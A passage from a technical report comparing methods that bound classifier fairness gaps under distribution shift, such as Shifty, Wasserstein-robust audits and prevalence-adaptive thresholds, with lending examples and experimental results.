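Shifty calculates an interval for each of the two rates in a fairness gap, wide enough that both intervals contain the true rates with probability 1 − δ. It then finds the largest gap that the intervals allow. Suppose the test part contains 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with half of each group in each region. If the 5% risk is split equally between the two intervals, they run from 0.32 to 0.40 for women and from 0.45 to 0.55 for men. The gap could then be as large as 0.23, although the best estimate is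 0.14. With 10,000 women and 10,000 men, the upper bound falls to 0.17.

Shifty returns the classifier if the upper bound is within the limit, and otherwise returns "no solution found". With a limit of 0.15, the classifier in the example would fail at both sample sizes, even though its actual gap of 0.14 is below the limit.

The bound has two known weaknesses. The t-test is exact only for normally distributed values, which yes-or-no decisions are not, so Giguere and colleagues advise a different kind of interval for very small datasets. Their way of combining intervals also ignores any dependence between the rates, which keeps the bound valid but can make it larger than necessary.

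### When the new proportions are uncertain

A lender may know only that region 2 will supply between 50% and 80% of applicants. Shifty then searches that range for the proportions that give the highest upper bound and compares that bound with the limit. In the example, if region 2 supplies a share q of applicants, the gap is 0.3q − 0.1 over this range, so it is largest at 80%, where it reaches 0.14. If the lender extended the range to 100%, the worst-case gap would rise to 0.20, and fewer classifiers would pass.

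Giguere and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the true proportions fall outside the range or if anything changes within a region. For example, a recession could make applicants in region 2 less likely to repay.

### Tests on census and exam data

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on two datasets, each with a different pair of attributes.

| | Adult census data | Brazilian exam data |
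|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 48,842 people, US, 1994 | 43,303 university students |
| Prediction | Income above $50,000 | Grade average above 3.0 out of 4.0 |
| Groups compared for fairness | Black and white people | Women and men |
| Attribute that shifted | Sex | Race |
| Shift, when known exactly | One sex falls from 32.4% to 15.0% | One race rises from 0.6% to 30.0%, and the largest falls from 87.1% to 60.0% |
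| Range for the first group listed above | 16.2% to 66.1% | 0.4% to 30.4% |
| Limit on the acceptance gap | 0.05 | 0.10 |

They treated each dataset as a complete population, drew training sets from it at random and changed its proportions to create the target. For an uncertain shift, they searched the range for the proportions that made each classifier most unfair. With this setup, they could calculate every classifier's true gap exactly. Only the proportions changed, so the experiments show how well the statistical test works when its assumptions about the shift are correct.

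A plausible range can miss a shift. In the census experiments, the exact shift, to 15.0%, lies just below the range of 16.2% to 66.1% used for uncertain shifts. A developer who relied on that range would have no guarantee for the exact shift.

The comparison covered four existing approaches:

- Seldonian algorithms use the same kind of high-confidence test but assume that source and target match.
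- Fairlearn, a software toolkit, limits the fairness gap during training.
- Fairness Constraints also acts during training but offers no guarantee.
- RFLearn aims for fairness under covariate shift without using target data, again with no guarantee.

Giguere and colleagues applied five constraints: demographic parity, a ratio of at least 0.8 between the groups' acceptance rates, equalized odds, and separate limits on the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. In their formulas, they label the false positive limit "equal opportunity" and the false negative limit "predictive equality", the reverse of normal usage. They note that Fairness Constraints was not designed for demographic parity or the ratio, and that Fairlearn was not designed for the ratio, so some of the failures on those two criteria are unsurprising.

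When the shift was known exactly, Shifty returned an unfair classifier in no more than 5% of runs in every experiment, as guaranteed. Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn often exceeded that rate, with some exceptions, such as Fairlearn under the false positive limit on the census data. On the exam data, Fairlearn and RFLearn had failure rates close to 5% for several constraints but often exceeded 5% after the shift.

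Shifty's accuracy on the census data was close to that of the best competing method, and it usually returned a classifier when it had enough training data. But on the exam data, Shifty tended to return no solution under equalized odds and the two separate error-rate limits. Every competing method produced unfair classifiers in more than 5% of runs under these constraints.

Giguere and colleagues attribute the missing solutions to strict limits, but the size of the shift probably also contributed. A race that made up 0.6% of the source had to represent 30% of the target, so each of its records counted about 50 times. By the standard formula for weighted samples, 5,000 test records would give an estimate about as precise as 320 records drawn from the target. The census shift was much milder, and 5,000 records would give an estimate about as precise as 4,400 from the target.

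Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments with slightly adjusted versions of the original code, which took 80 hours to run. They confirmed the fairness guarantee for both known and uncertain shifts, but could not confirm that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough data.

One reason was that Shifty and its competitors used different types of classifier and training procedures, so a difference in accuracy might not come from the fairness test. The original paper also reported its results only as graphs, and some settings in the code differed from those in the text. Buchner and colleagues add that Shifty works with any classifier in theory, but the original code trains only with CMA-ES, a trial-and-error search that needs more time, computing power and data than standard training.

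### Keeping the overall acceptance rate stable

The method of Taturyan and colleagues, from September 2026, deals with a shift in the protected groups themselves, which can change the acceptance rate for the population as a whole. That matters to a lender with a fixed budget, for example. If s is group B's share of applicants, then

overall acceptance rate = rate of A + s × (rate of B − rate of A).

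In the original lending example, the classifier accepted 56% of group A and 38% of group B. If s is group B's share of applicants, the overall acceptance rate is 0.56 − 0.18s, which falls from 0.47 to 0.43 when group B grows from 50% to 70% of applicants. The size of the slope, 0.18, is the demographic parity gap, so the overall rate is the same at every s only if demographic parity holds. Equal opportunity works the same way, with the overall true positive rate in place of the acceptance rate and group B's share of repayers in place of its share of applicants.

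Taturyan and colleagues use this link to control the fairness gap and the overall rate together. The developer picks a range for s and a target rate c, and training keeps the average squared distance between the overall rate and c below a limit ε. That average has two parts:

average of (overall rate − c)² = gap² × variance of s + (average overall rate − c)².

The first part is small only if the gap is small, and the second only if the overall rate is close to the target. An ordinary demographic parity constraint controls only the gap. By default, c is the average prediction of a model trained without a constraint. Accuracy was highest when c was near that value and fell to that of a constant prediction when c was extreme.

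The training procedure has three steps:

1. Draw 30 values of s from the range and train a logistic regression for each, reweighting the training data to match.
2. Calculate every model's overall rate at 60 further values of s.
3. Find the mixture of models with the lowest average error that satisfies the limit.

The third step is a second-order cone program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve to the best possible answer. If αₖ is the weight on model k, the program is

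minimize Σ αₖ × errorₖ, subject to ‖Aα − c‖ ≤ √(60ε), with αₖ ≥ 0 and Σ αₖ = 1.

Each row of A gives the models' overall rates at one value of s, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The objective is the average of the models' separate errors, which is never lower than the mixture's error. Using this average makes the problem easy to solve, but the chosen mixture may not be the most accurate one available.

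The mixture can also include two constant models, one that accepts everyone and one that accepts no one. Combining these two gives every applicant the same chance of acceptance, which always meets the limit. The method therefore always has a solution, although strict limits reduce accuracy.

### What the deployment guarantee covers

The theorem of Taturyan and colleagues limits how far the overall rate can be from c, for every group share in the chosen range at once:

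|overall rate − c| ≤ (√ε + sampling error) × (1 + |s − mean of s| / standard deviation of s).

If the range is 5% to 95% and ε corresponds to a fairness gap of 0.01, the overall rate stays within 0.003 of the target when the groups are equal in size and within 0.007 at either end of the range. These figures ignore sampling error.

This guarantee covers the overall rate, not the gap between groups. The theorem also bounds the gap, and that bound carries over to the target because a change in group shares alone cannot alter the gap. Neither bound covers the example of the two regions, where women's share of applicants stayed at 50% while the gap rose from 0.05 to 0.14. The guarantee also assumes that the lender accepts each applicant with probability equal to the mixture's output. It would not apply if the lender instead accepted everyone with an output above 0.5.

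Limiting the shift to one proportion makes these bounds much tighter than a guarantee for every distribution within a set distance of the source.

### The two methods on the same data

Taturyan and colleagues trained both methods on 80,000 Californians from the American Community Survey and tested them on 11 other states, where 68% to 95% of residents were white. The task was again to predict income, and the fairness limit was 0.01. These are the results for demographic parity.

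| Method | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest distance of overall rate from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.751 | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| Fairlearn | 0.760 | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| Post-processing | 0.753 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Stability method | 0.764 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Shifty | 0.651 | 0.006 | 0.403 |

The stability method kept the overall rate closest to the target and was the most accurate. Its gap of 0.052 was still five times the limit, because the states differ in more than their racial composition. The other methods' results also show this. If only composition varied, the slope of the overall rate across states would equal the fairness gap, but for the post-processed classifier the slope was 0.217 and the gap was 0.040. The theorem's assumption therefore describes these states poorly, and the theorem does not explain the stability method's good result there.

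Shifty had by far the smallest gap, but its accuracy was about 0.11 below the other methods'. Shifty does not aim for a target rate, so its distance from the target does not violate its guarantee. That distance does suggest that its classifiers gave nearly everyone the same prediction. For equal opportunity, Shifty's gap was 0.003, and its overall true positive rate was as much as 0.605 from the target.

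The sample size can explain this. If a classifier accepts 40% of each group and shows no gap in the test, Shifty would still need about 48,000 test records from each group to establish, at a 5% risk, that the true gap is below 0.01. The 80,000 training records could not supply that many. A classifier that accepts almost no one can pass with far fewer records because its acceptance rates hardly vary from sample to sample. When the limit is very strict for the amount of data, the test therefore favors classifiers that are fair but of little use.

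Results on the Adult and COMPAS data were similar. Shifty reached small gaps, but its accuracy stayed close to 0.5 on COMPAS and was up to 0.3 lower than an unconstrained model's on Adult. Giguere and colleagues had found almost no loss of accuracy on Adult, but they limited the acceptance gap to 0.05, while Taturyan and colleagues tried limits as low as 0.005. The stability method had the steadiest overall rate on both datasets. It traded off accuracy and fairness better than Fairlearn and post-processing on COMPAS, but worse on Adult when the demographic parity limit was strict.

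Neither method was consistently faster. For demographic parity, a typical Shifty run took 178 seconds on Adult, compared with 10 seconds for the stability method. On the survey data, Shifty took 39 seconds and the stability method took 248.

### The cost of returning no classifier

On Adult and COMPAS, Shifty found no solution in up to 5 of the 10 runs at some limits. On the survey data, this happened in 1 of 60 runs. Taturyan and colleagues discarded these runs and averaged the rest, so the accuracy figures cover only runs in which Shifty produced a classifier.

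Shifty's guarantee counts "no solution found" as a fair result. Giguere and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that never returned a classifier would therefore satisfy the guarantee, so they also measured how often Shifty returned one.

The 5% risk also applies to all training runs, including those that end without a classifier. If Shifty returned a classifier in only 10% of runs, half of those classifiers could be unfair without breaking the guarantee. A developer whose runs often end without a classifier therefore has less reason to trust one that passes.

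The lender still has to decide on applications when no classifier passes. If it goes back to its old model, applicants face whatever gap that model has under the new proportions, which Shifty's guarantee does not cover. If loan officers decide instead, their untested decisions may also be unequal.

The lender could also try again with more test records, which would narrow the margin for chance without weakening the guarantee. A looser fairness limit, a narrower range of proportions or a higher δ also makes passing easier, but each gives applicants less protection. Testing several candidates on the same records raises the risk that an unfair one passes. Each unfair candidate has up to a 5% chance of passing, so if the lender tests ten of them, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 50%.

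## Training and auditing against the worst case within a set distance

The guarantees of Shifty and the stability method no longer apply if the people within a group or region change, for example if repayers in group B start applying with weaker files. Another family of fixed-level methods covers such changes by limiting the fairness gap on every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. The developer has to predict only the maximum size of the change, not its direction.

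### The min-max problem

Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q a distribution that the target might follow. The uncertainty set B contains every Q whose Wasserstein distance from P is at most δ, the radius. Training then solves

minimize over θ: max over Q in B of loss(Q, θ), subject to max over Q in B of |gap(Q, θ)| ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the model's weights, loss(Q, θ) for its average error on Q, gap(Q, θ) for its fairness gap on Q, and ε for the fairness limit. The inner maximum finds the distribution in B that is worst for a given model, and the outer minimum finds the model whose worst case is least bad. The distribution that maximizes the error may differ from the one that maximizes the gap, so the model has to be trained against both.

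*Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2021) presents a training method of this kind for equal opportunity. The problem can't be written exactly in a form that standard solvers can handle, so the method solves a stricter approximation. This version suits datasets of moderate size, and a faster version handles larger ones.

Ehyaei and colleagues work on the audit instead. An audit leaves the model as it is and calculates only the worst-case gap. They call a classifier ε-Wasserstein distributionally fair if

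max over Q in B of |gap(Q, θ)| ≤ ε,

where B now surrounds the sample of N records that the auditor holds. Under equalized odds, both gaps must meet the limit. The definition does not cover predictive parity, which compares people who received the same prediction rather than people with the same label.

### Why only people near the boundary matter

The audit's distance rules out any change of group or label, so only the files can change. A changed file affects the gap only if it moves the applicant across the decision boundary, which separates the files the model accepts from those it refuses. The search over infinitely many distributions therefore reduces to one number per applicant, the distance to the boundary.

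Suppose a lender accepts 50% of group A and 45% of group B, and no file may move farther than δ. Another 3% of group A are refused but lie within δ of the boundary, and 4% of group B are accepted but lie within δ of it. In the worst case, all of them cross. The acceptance rates become 0.53 and 0.41, and the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.12. In general,

worst-case gap = current gap + share of A refused within δ + share of B accepted within δ.

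Swapping the groups gives the worst case in the other direction. Two classifiers with the same measured gap can have very different worst cases if one has many more applicants near its boundary.

Ehyaei and colleagues also give a simpler upper limit on the increase, which is the share of all applicants within δ of the boundary divided by the smaller group's share of applicants. The limit is higher when one group is small, which makes fairness harder to certify. If 2% of applicants are within δ of the boundary, the limit is 0.04 for two equal groups but 0.20 if the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants.

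A limit on how far each file can move corresponds to q = ∞ in the Wasserstein distance. With a finite q, the limit applies to the average of distance^q, so some files can move far if others stay put. The auditor must then find the set of crossings that widens the gap most while keeping that average within the limit. This is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the items with the most total value that fit within a limited capacity.

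The audit algorithm, DRUNE, solves it as follows:

1. Calculate each applicant's distance to the boundary. For a linear model with score w·x + b, this is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. For other models, the algorithm finds the nearest boundary point by repeated approximation.
2. Keep the applicants whose crossing would widen the gap, namely refused members of group A and accepted members of group B.
3. Give each one a value of 1 divided by the size of their group, and a cost of distance^q.
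4. Move them across in order of value per unit of cost until the total cost reaches N × δ^q. The last crossing can count in part.
5. Add the total value to the measured gap.

With 1,000 applicants, q = 2 and δ = 0.01, the capacity is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. Ten applicants at a distance of 0.1 would use it up. If each group has 500 members, ten crossings widen the gap by 0.02. If all ten belong to a group of 100, they widen it by 0.10.

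The algorithm treats every input as continuous, so its worst case may include impossible files, such as one with a third of a missed payment. This can make the bound higher than necessary.

### The test on credit applications

Ehyaei and colleagues tested the audit on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity lines of credit, comparing applicants above and below the median age. They repeated the same procedure 10,000 times. Each time, they drew 1,000 records, trained a support vector machine (a classifier that seeks a boundary with a wide margin on either side), and set δ = 0.01 and q = 2. They then calculated three figures:

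- the empirical gap, measured on the 1,000 records
- the true gap, measured on the full dataset
- the worst-case gap, calculated by DRUNE from the 1,000 records.

The worst-case gap was usually larger than the true gap, as an upper bound should be. Ehyaei and colleagues show this in plots but do not state how often the bound failed or how far it exceeded the true gap on average. The paper's appendix lists different settings, with a radius of 0.001 and 1,000 runs.

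The full dataset is the population the samples came from, so this experiment involves no distribution shift. It shows that the chosen radius usually covered sampling error, which is useful because in a separate experiment the gap of a single fixed model varied widely between samples of 1,000 records. The first experiment does not show that the same radius would cover next year's applicants.

### Certificates that allow prevalence to change

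A recession that lowers prevalence in group B lies outside this uncertainty set at any radius. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, use a distance that allows such changes. The Hellinger distance between two sets of shares p and q is

H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)).

The Hellinger distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The certificate is an upper limit on the model's average error on any distribution Q that is within a Hellinger distance ρ of the training data and has the same prevalence in every group.

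In the simpler version, only the shares of four cells can change: repayers and defaulters in each of groups A and B. The model's error within each cell stays the same, so standard software can find the worst mix of cells exactly. This version covers any combination of prevalence shift and demographic shift that leads to equal prevalences. The general version also lets the files within each cell change, which makes its bound looser. Kang and colleagues checked both versions on six datasets against 30,000 randomly generated target distributions. The certificate was close to the worst error they found in the simpler version and further above it in the general one.

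The certificate limits the fairness gap only indirectly. If the error in every cell is at most ε, then the demographic parity gap and both equalized-odds gaps on Q are also at most ε. In the lending example from the start of the report, the error is 0.20 in all four cells, so the bound on each gap is 0.20. The actual gaps would be zero, because the two groups have equal error rates and, on Q, equal prevalence.

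Kang and colleagues chose populations with equal prevalence because demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold there. Few lenders will encounter such a population, and the certificate does not apply when prevalence differs between groups.

### Treating a shift as a change in the model's weights

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, place the uncertainty set around the model's weights instead of the data. They first note that moving the source records suitably can turn the source distribution into any target distribution, so the model's average loss on the target equals its average loss on the moved records.

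The next step is to replace the shift in the data with a change in the model's weights. When the records move slightly, the loss changes by approximately their movement times the slope of the loss with respect to the data. A small change in the weights alters the loss by approximately that change times the slope with respect to the weights. A neural network has many weights, and only the average loss has to match. So if the slope with respect to the weights is not zero, some change in the weights gives the same average loss on the original data as the original weights give on the shifted data.

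Jiang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each group's average prediction. They start from the inequality

parity gap in target ≤ parity gap in source + Δ(A) + Δ(B),

where Δ is the distance that a group's average prediction moves between source and target. Chen and colleagues also add the two groups' movements in their bounds, but they calculate them from a limit on the data shift. Jiang and colleagues estimate each movement as the largest rise in the group's average prediction that any weight change of length ρ or less can cause. Training then minimizes

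prediction error + λ × (parity gap in source + largest rise for A + largest rise for B),

where λ sets the importance of fairness. They call the method robust fairness regularization (RFR).

Finding the largest rise exactly would be slow, so each update uses two forward and two backward passes through the network:

1. A forward pass computes a group's average prediction, and a backward pass computes its gradient g, the direction in which a change in weights raises the prediction fastest.
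2. The algorithm temporarily moves the weights by ρ × g/‖g‖, a step of length ρ in that direction.
3. A second forward and backward pass computes the gradient at the moved weights.
4. The algorithm restores the original weights and updates them with this second gradient, along with the gradients for prediction error and the source parity gap.

The largest rise is a difference between two average predictions, so its gradient should be the second gradient minus g. The published formula omits the subtraction. Used as published, it would also push both groups' average predictions down, and accepting fewer people can by itself narrow a gap.

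The link between weights and data also doesn't determine how large ρ should be. Suppose a shift raises group A's average prediction by 0.06 and g has length 2. The smallest weight change with the same effect has a length of about 0.06/2 = 0.03. If training then reduces the length of g to 0.5, the smallest such change has a length of about 0.06/0.5 = 0.12. A model can thus become less sensitive to changes in its weights without becoming less sensitive to changes in the data, so experiments are needed to test whether the method protects against real shifts.

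### Results on real and artificial shifts

Jiang and colleagues tested RFR on two tasks from the American Community Survey, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 and whether a person has a job. The groups were women and men. One shift was from 2016 to 2018 and the other from Michigan to California. The table gives averages over five runs, with accuracy in percent followed by the demographic parity gap in percentage points. The parity penalty is RFR's objective without the two worst-case terms. Adversarial training penalizes a model if a second network can guess a person's group from the model's predictions.

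| Shift and task | No constraint | Parity penalty | Adversarial training | RFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018, income | 77.8 / 3.26 | 77.7 / 2.09 | 75.9 / 2.41 | 77.5 / 1.36 |
| 2016 to 2018, employment | 80.5 / 1.07 | 80.4 / 0.77 | 79.6 / 1.17 | 80.4 / 0.61 |
| Michigan to California, income | 75.6 / 5.22 | 75.5 / 2.88 | 73.4 / 1.04 | 74.6 / 1.35 |
| Michigan to California, employment | 79.0 / 0.73 | 75.3 / 0.42 | 77.6 / 0.61 | 78.8 / 0.44 |

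When the data shifted over time, RFR had the smallest gap on both tasks and lost almost no accuracy. When they shifted between states, another method had a smaller gap on each task but was less accurate. The gaps in true positive rates showed the same pattern.

The gains under shifts over time were small in absolute terms, at most 0.73 points compared with the parity penalty, and even the unconstrained models had gaps below 5 points. Some of the gain may also be unrelated to shift. When Jiang and colleagues mixed the years and states at random, which removes the shift, RFR's gap on the income task was still 29% smaller than the parity penalty's (1.88 points compared with 2.66). Under the shift from 2016 to 2018, it was 35% smaller.

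They also created artificial shifts by choosing source records whose main pattern of inputs differed from the target's. The next table compares RFR's parity gap, in percentage points, with the smallest gap among the other methods.

| Size of shift | Adult census: RFR / best other | Income: RFR / best other | Employment: RFR / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.44 / 0.83 | 1.84 / 1.96 | 0.71 / 0.86 |
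| Medium | 0.46 / 1.07 | 1.82 / 2.22 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Large | 1.75 / 1.28 | 1.80 / 1.60 | 0.74 / 0.70 |

RFR was best on all three datasets at the smallest shift and on none at the largest, although some differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to the method's approximation, which holds only for mild shifts.

### Choosing the radius

The radius is the fixed level of drift in all these methods, but its scale differs. The audit's δ is a distance between files, so its meaning depends on how the analyst scales income, debt and other inputs. Kang and colleagues' ρ is a number between 0 and 1, and Jiang and colleagues' ρ is a distance between sets of weights. An analyst therefore can't use a radius of 0.01 in one method to choose the radius for another.

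If the radius is too small, the target distribution may fall outside it. Kang and colleagues' method may also fail to produce a certificate, because no distribution with equal prevalences lies within that radius of the training data. In the original lending example, with prevalences of 0.60 and 0.30, the nearest such distribution is at a Hellinger distance of 0.11.

Sampling error also sets a minimum for the radius δ. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the worst-case gap calculated from a sample is at least as large as the gap in the population, provided that δ > α/√N and the sample size N is large enough. Because α grows as δ shrinks, halving the smallest valid radius takes about 16 times as much data. The constants in the proof are so large that, for demographic parity between two equal groups and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem requires more than 100,000 records.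 It therefore does not explain the good results with 1,000 HELOC records.

The theorem covers only the population that the sample came from. A target population that has shifted needs a larger radius. One option is to take a radius large enough to contain the original population and add the expected shift. However, when there are many inputs, the radius needed to contain the original population shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. By Ehyaei and colleagues' formula, a thousand times as much data would reduce it by only 29% for files with 20 inputs.

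A large radius makes the bound less useful. Consider two equal groups with applicants spread evenly near the boundary, so that each strip 0.01 wide on the relevant side holds 0.4% of a group. For q = 2, the audit gives these results:

| Radius δ | Applicants cross from as far as | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

With a fairness limit of 0.05, a classifier with no measured gap would pass at a radius of 0.001 and fail at 0.01. The two settings that Ehyaei and colleagues' paper gives for the HELOC test could therefore give opposite verdicts. The added gap grows as δ^(2/3) in this example, so a tenfold increase in the radius multiplies it by 4.6. If the strip next to the boundary were empty, the added gap would grow as δ² at first, so a small radius would add very little.

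When the radius is large enough, the audit can move every applicant whose crossing of the decision boundary would widen the gap. The worst case is then a population in which the model accepts all of group A and none of group B, so the bound is 1 for any classifier and is uninformative. For q = 2, this happens once δ² reaches the squared distance to the boundary averaged over all applicants, with a distance of zero for those who do not need to cross. If half the applicants would have to cross and their squared distances average 1, the bound reaches 1 at a radius of √0.5, or about 0.71.

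In training, too much protection can also reduce accuracy. Ehyaei and colleagues did not train models with their constraint, so they have no figures for this loss. In Jiang and colleagues' largest artificial shift on the income task, RFR had an accuracy of 74.2% and a parity gap of 1.80 points, while the parity penalty alone had 78.2% and 1.60. This shows that worst-case training can lose accuracy without improving fairness, though it does not isolate the effect of the radius. When Jiang and colleagues varied ρ alone, accuracy and the parity gap were both sensitive to it, especially on the income task, and a larger ρ did not always reduce the gap. Their explanation is that real shifts differ from the worst case and that the algorithm finds the worst case only approximately. The best ρ depended on the dataset and the size of the shift.

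### Estimating the radius from new data

None of these three methods estimates its radius from target data. Kang and colleagues call theirs a "user-specified distance threshold", and Ehyaei and colleagues link δ to the sample size but not to observed drift. Jiang and colleagues consider it intractable to choose the best settings without target data. They suggest that future work could tune the settings with a few target records, or with unlabelled target inputs and a method that predicts the model's error on those inputs.

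Unlabelled records alone are not enough to set the radius for the Wasserstein audit, because measuring its distance requires labels. Within each group, the distance compares repayers with earlier repayers and defaulters with earlier defaulters. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), which does not deal with fairness, explains that, in general, unlabelled target data reveal the distribution of inputs but not the distribution within each class, and that collecting more of them does not help unless some assumption links source and target.

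Unlabelled records can show that a radius is too small. If prevalence and group proportions have not changed, the distance between all of a group's old files and all of its new ones cannot exceed the distance calculated separately for repayers and defaulters. So if a lender finds that both groups' files are 0.05 from last year's, a radius of 0.01 does not cover the shift, apart from sampling error. If the distance is below 0.01, the radius may still be too small, because changes among repayers and defaulters can cancel out when their files are combined.

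A lender with several years of repayment records could instead measure how far the data moved from each year to the next and set the radius to the largest movement. This would base the radius on evidence, but the next shift could be larger than any earlier one. Estimating the shift from new applications is easier under a narrower assumption about it, such as the one that lets Asiaee and Aryan estimate prevalence from unlabelled files.

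## Resetting decision thresholds from estimated prevalence

Because a prevalence shift changes only the mix of repayers and defaulters in a group, a lender can estimate the new mix from new applications, long before anyone repays or defaults. Asiaee and Aryan build a drift-adaptive method on this idea. They call it TAP-GPPS, for "target-aware post-processing under group-conditional prior probability shift", the last five words being their name for a prevalence shift within each group. The method leaves the model alone and works in three steps:

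1. Estimate each group's new prevalence from unlabelled target records.
2. Correct the model's predicted probabilities to match the new prevalence.
3. Choose a cut-off for each group so that the acceptance rates are equal.

### Estimating prevalence without labels

Asiaee and Aryan tried two estimators. The simpler one is black box shift estimation (BBSE), which Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed for data without groups. With two classes, it amounts to solving the acceptance-rate formula for prevalence:

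π(target) = (acceptance rate in target − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The two error rates come from labelled source data, and the acceptance rate comes from running the old classifier on new files and counting how many it accepts. In the lending example, group B had a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. After the factory closure, the classifier accepts 32% of the group's new applicants, so the estimated prevalence is (0.32 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.20, which is correct.

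BBSE works even if the classifier is inaccurate or its probabilities are wrong, as long as the TPR and FPR differ. But a weak classifier gives a noisy estimate, because the formula divides any error in the acceptance rate by TPR − FPR. With 500 new applicants, the acceptance rate has a standard error of about 0.02. The resulting standard error of the prevalence estimate is about 0.035 when TPR − FPR is 0.6 and about 0.07 when it is 0.3.

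The other estimator uses the model's scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) bases it on expectation-maximization (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities from incomplete data. The estimator starts with the source prevalence as its estimate. It then repeatedly corrects every new applicant's probability of repaying to match the current estimate and averages the corrected probabilities to get the next one.

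Suppose the model gives applicants in group B only two scores, 24/38 = 0.63 if it accepts them and 6/62 = 0.10 if it refuses them. EM starts from a prevalence of 0.30, and its estimates fall to 0.268, 0.247, 0.233 and eventually 0.20. With only two scores, EM and BBSE give the same answer. With a full range of scores, EM can be more precise because it distinguishes a clear acceptance from a narrow one.

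Saerens and colleagues used artificial data to compare EM with a method that uses the same kind of calculation as BBSE. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of each class, applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| True prevalence | EM estimate | Estimate from error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
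| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods underestimated large shifts, but EM underestimated them less. Part of the error in the last column probably arose because Saerens and colleagues measured the network's error rates on its training records, where networks usually make fewer errors than on new records. Asiaee and Aryan avoid this by measuring error rates on separate validation records.

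EM's weakness is that it needs calibrated scores. Of the people given a probability of 0.7, for example, about 70% should turn out positive. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) notes that EM does worse than BBSE when applied to raw scores. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that EM does better than BBSE with suitable calibration. It also found that temperature scaling, the calibration method Asiaee and Aryan use, was usually not the best choice. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant, so it cannot correct a model that rates one class too high throughout. Variants with an extra term for each class did better.

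*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes an estimator that depends less on calibration. It counts the most confident predictions first, then corrects the remaining records one at a time and updates the estimate after each. It beat EM on two standard image datasets, but the paper does not test it on separate demographic groups.

Estimating prevalence separately in each group matters because opposite changes can cancel out. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, give the example of a disease whose prevalence falls from 0.2 to 0.1 among people up to 40 and rises from 0.4 to 0.5 among older people. If the two age groups are equal in size, overall prevalence stays at 0.3, and an estimator that ignores age detects no shift. Their method also uses EM, but it fits one regression that predicts prevalence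 from attributes such as age. That could suit a lender with many groups that are each too small for a separate estimate.

### Correcting a probability and choosing the cut-offs

Let p be an applicant's probability of repaying according to the old model. Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability

p(target) = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)),

where w₁ = π(target)/π(source) and w₀ = (1 − π(target))/(1 − π(source)).

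Suppose a group B applicant has p = 0.50 and prevalence in the group has fallen from 0.30 to 0.20. Then w₁ = 0.20/0.30 = 0.667 and w₀ = 0.80/0.70 = 1.143, so the corrected probability is 0.333/(0.333 + 0.571) = 0.37. The correction multiplies every group B applicant's odds of repaying by 0.667/1.143 = 0.58.

TAP-GPPS then tries a series of acceptance rates, each shared by all groups. For each rate, it finds every group's cut-off by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible cut-offs and keeping the half that contains the one that gives that rate. It counts acceptances on the unlabelled target records.

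To choose among the acceptance rates, the method estimates how many mistakes each would cause. Under prevalence shift this too is possible without target labels, because

error rate = Σ over groups of (group's share) × [π × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × FPR].

The TPR and FPR at each cut-off come from source data, and the prevalences and group shares come from the target. TAP-GPPS picks the acceptance rate with the lowest estimated error among those that keep the parity gap within a chosen tolerance.

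### Results on synthetic and resampled data

Asiaee and Aryan first tested the method on the artificial data they had used to check their formulas. The two groups' prevalences were 0.3 and 0.5 in the source and were swapped in the target. The table gives averages over ten runs. The equalized-odds gap is again the sum of the gaps in TPR and FPR.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Predictive value gap |
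|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| New cut-offs, no correction | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| TAP-GPPS with EM | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |
| TAP-GPPS with BBSE | 0.811 | 0.020 | 0.154 | 0.228 |
| Cut-offs tuned on target labels | 0.818 | 0.037 | 0.104 | 0.196 |

TAP-GPPS cut the parity gap by about four fifths but lowered accuracy by nearly two points. It also raised the equalized-odds gap about fivefold and widened the gap in predictive value. The shift had left equalized odds intact, so a lender committed to that criterion would have done better to keep the original thresholds.

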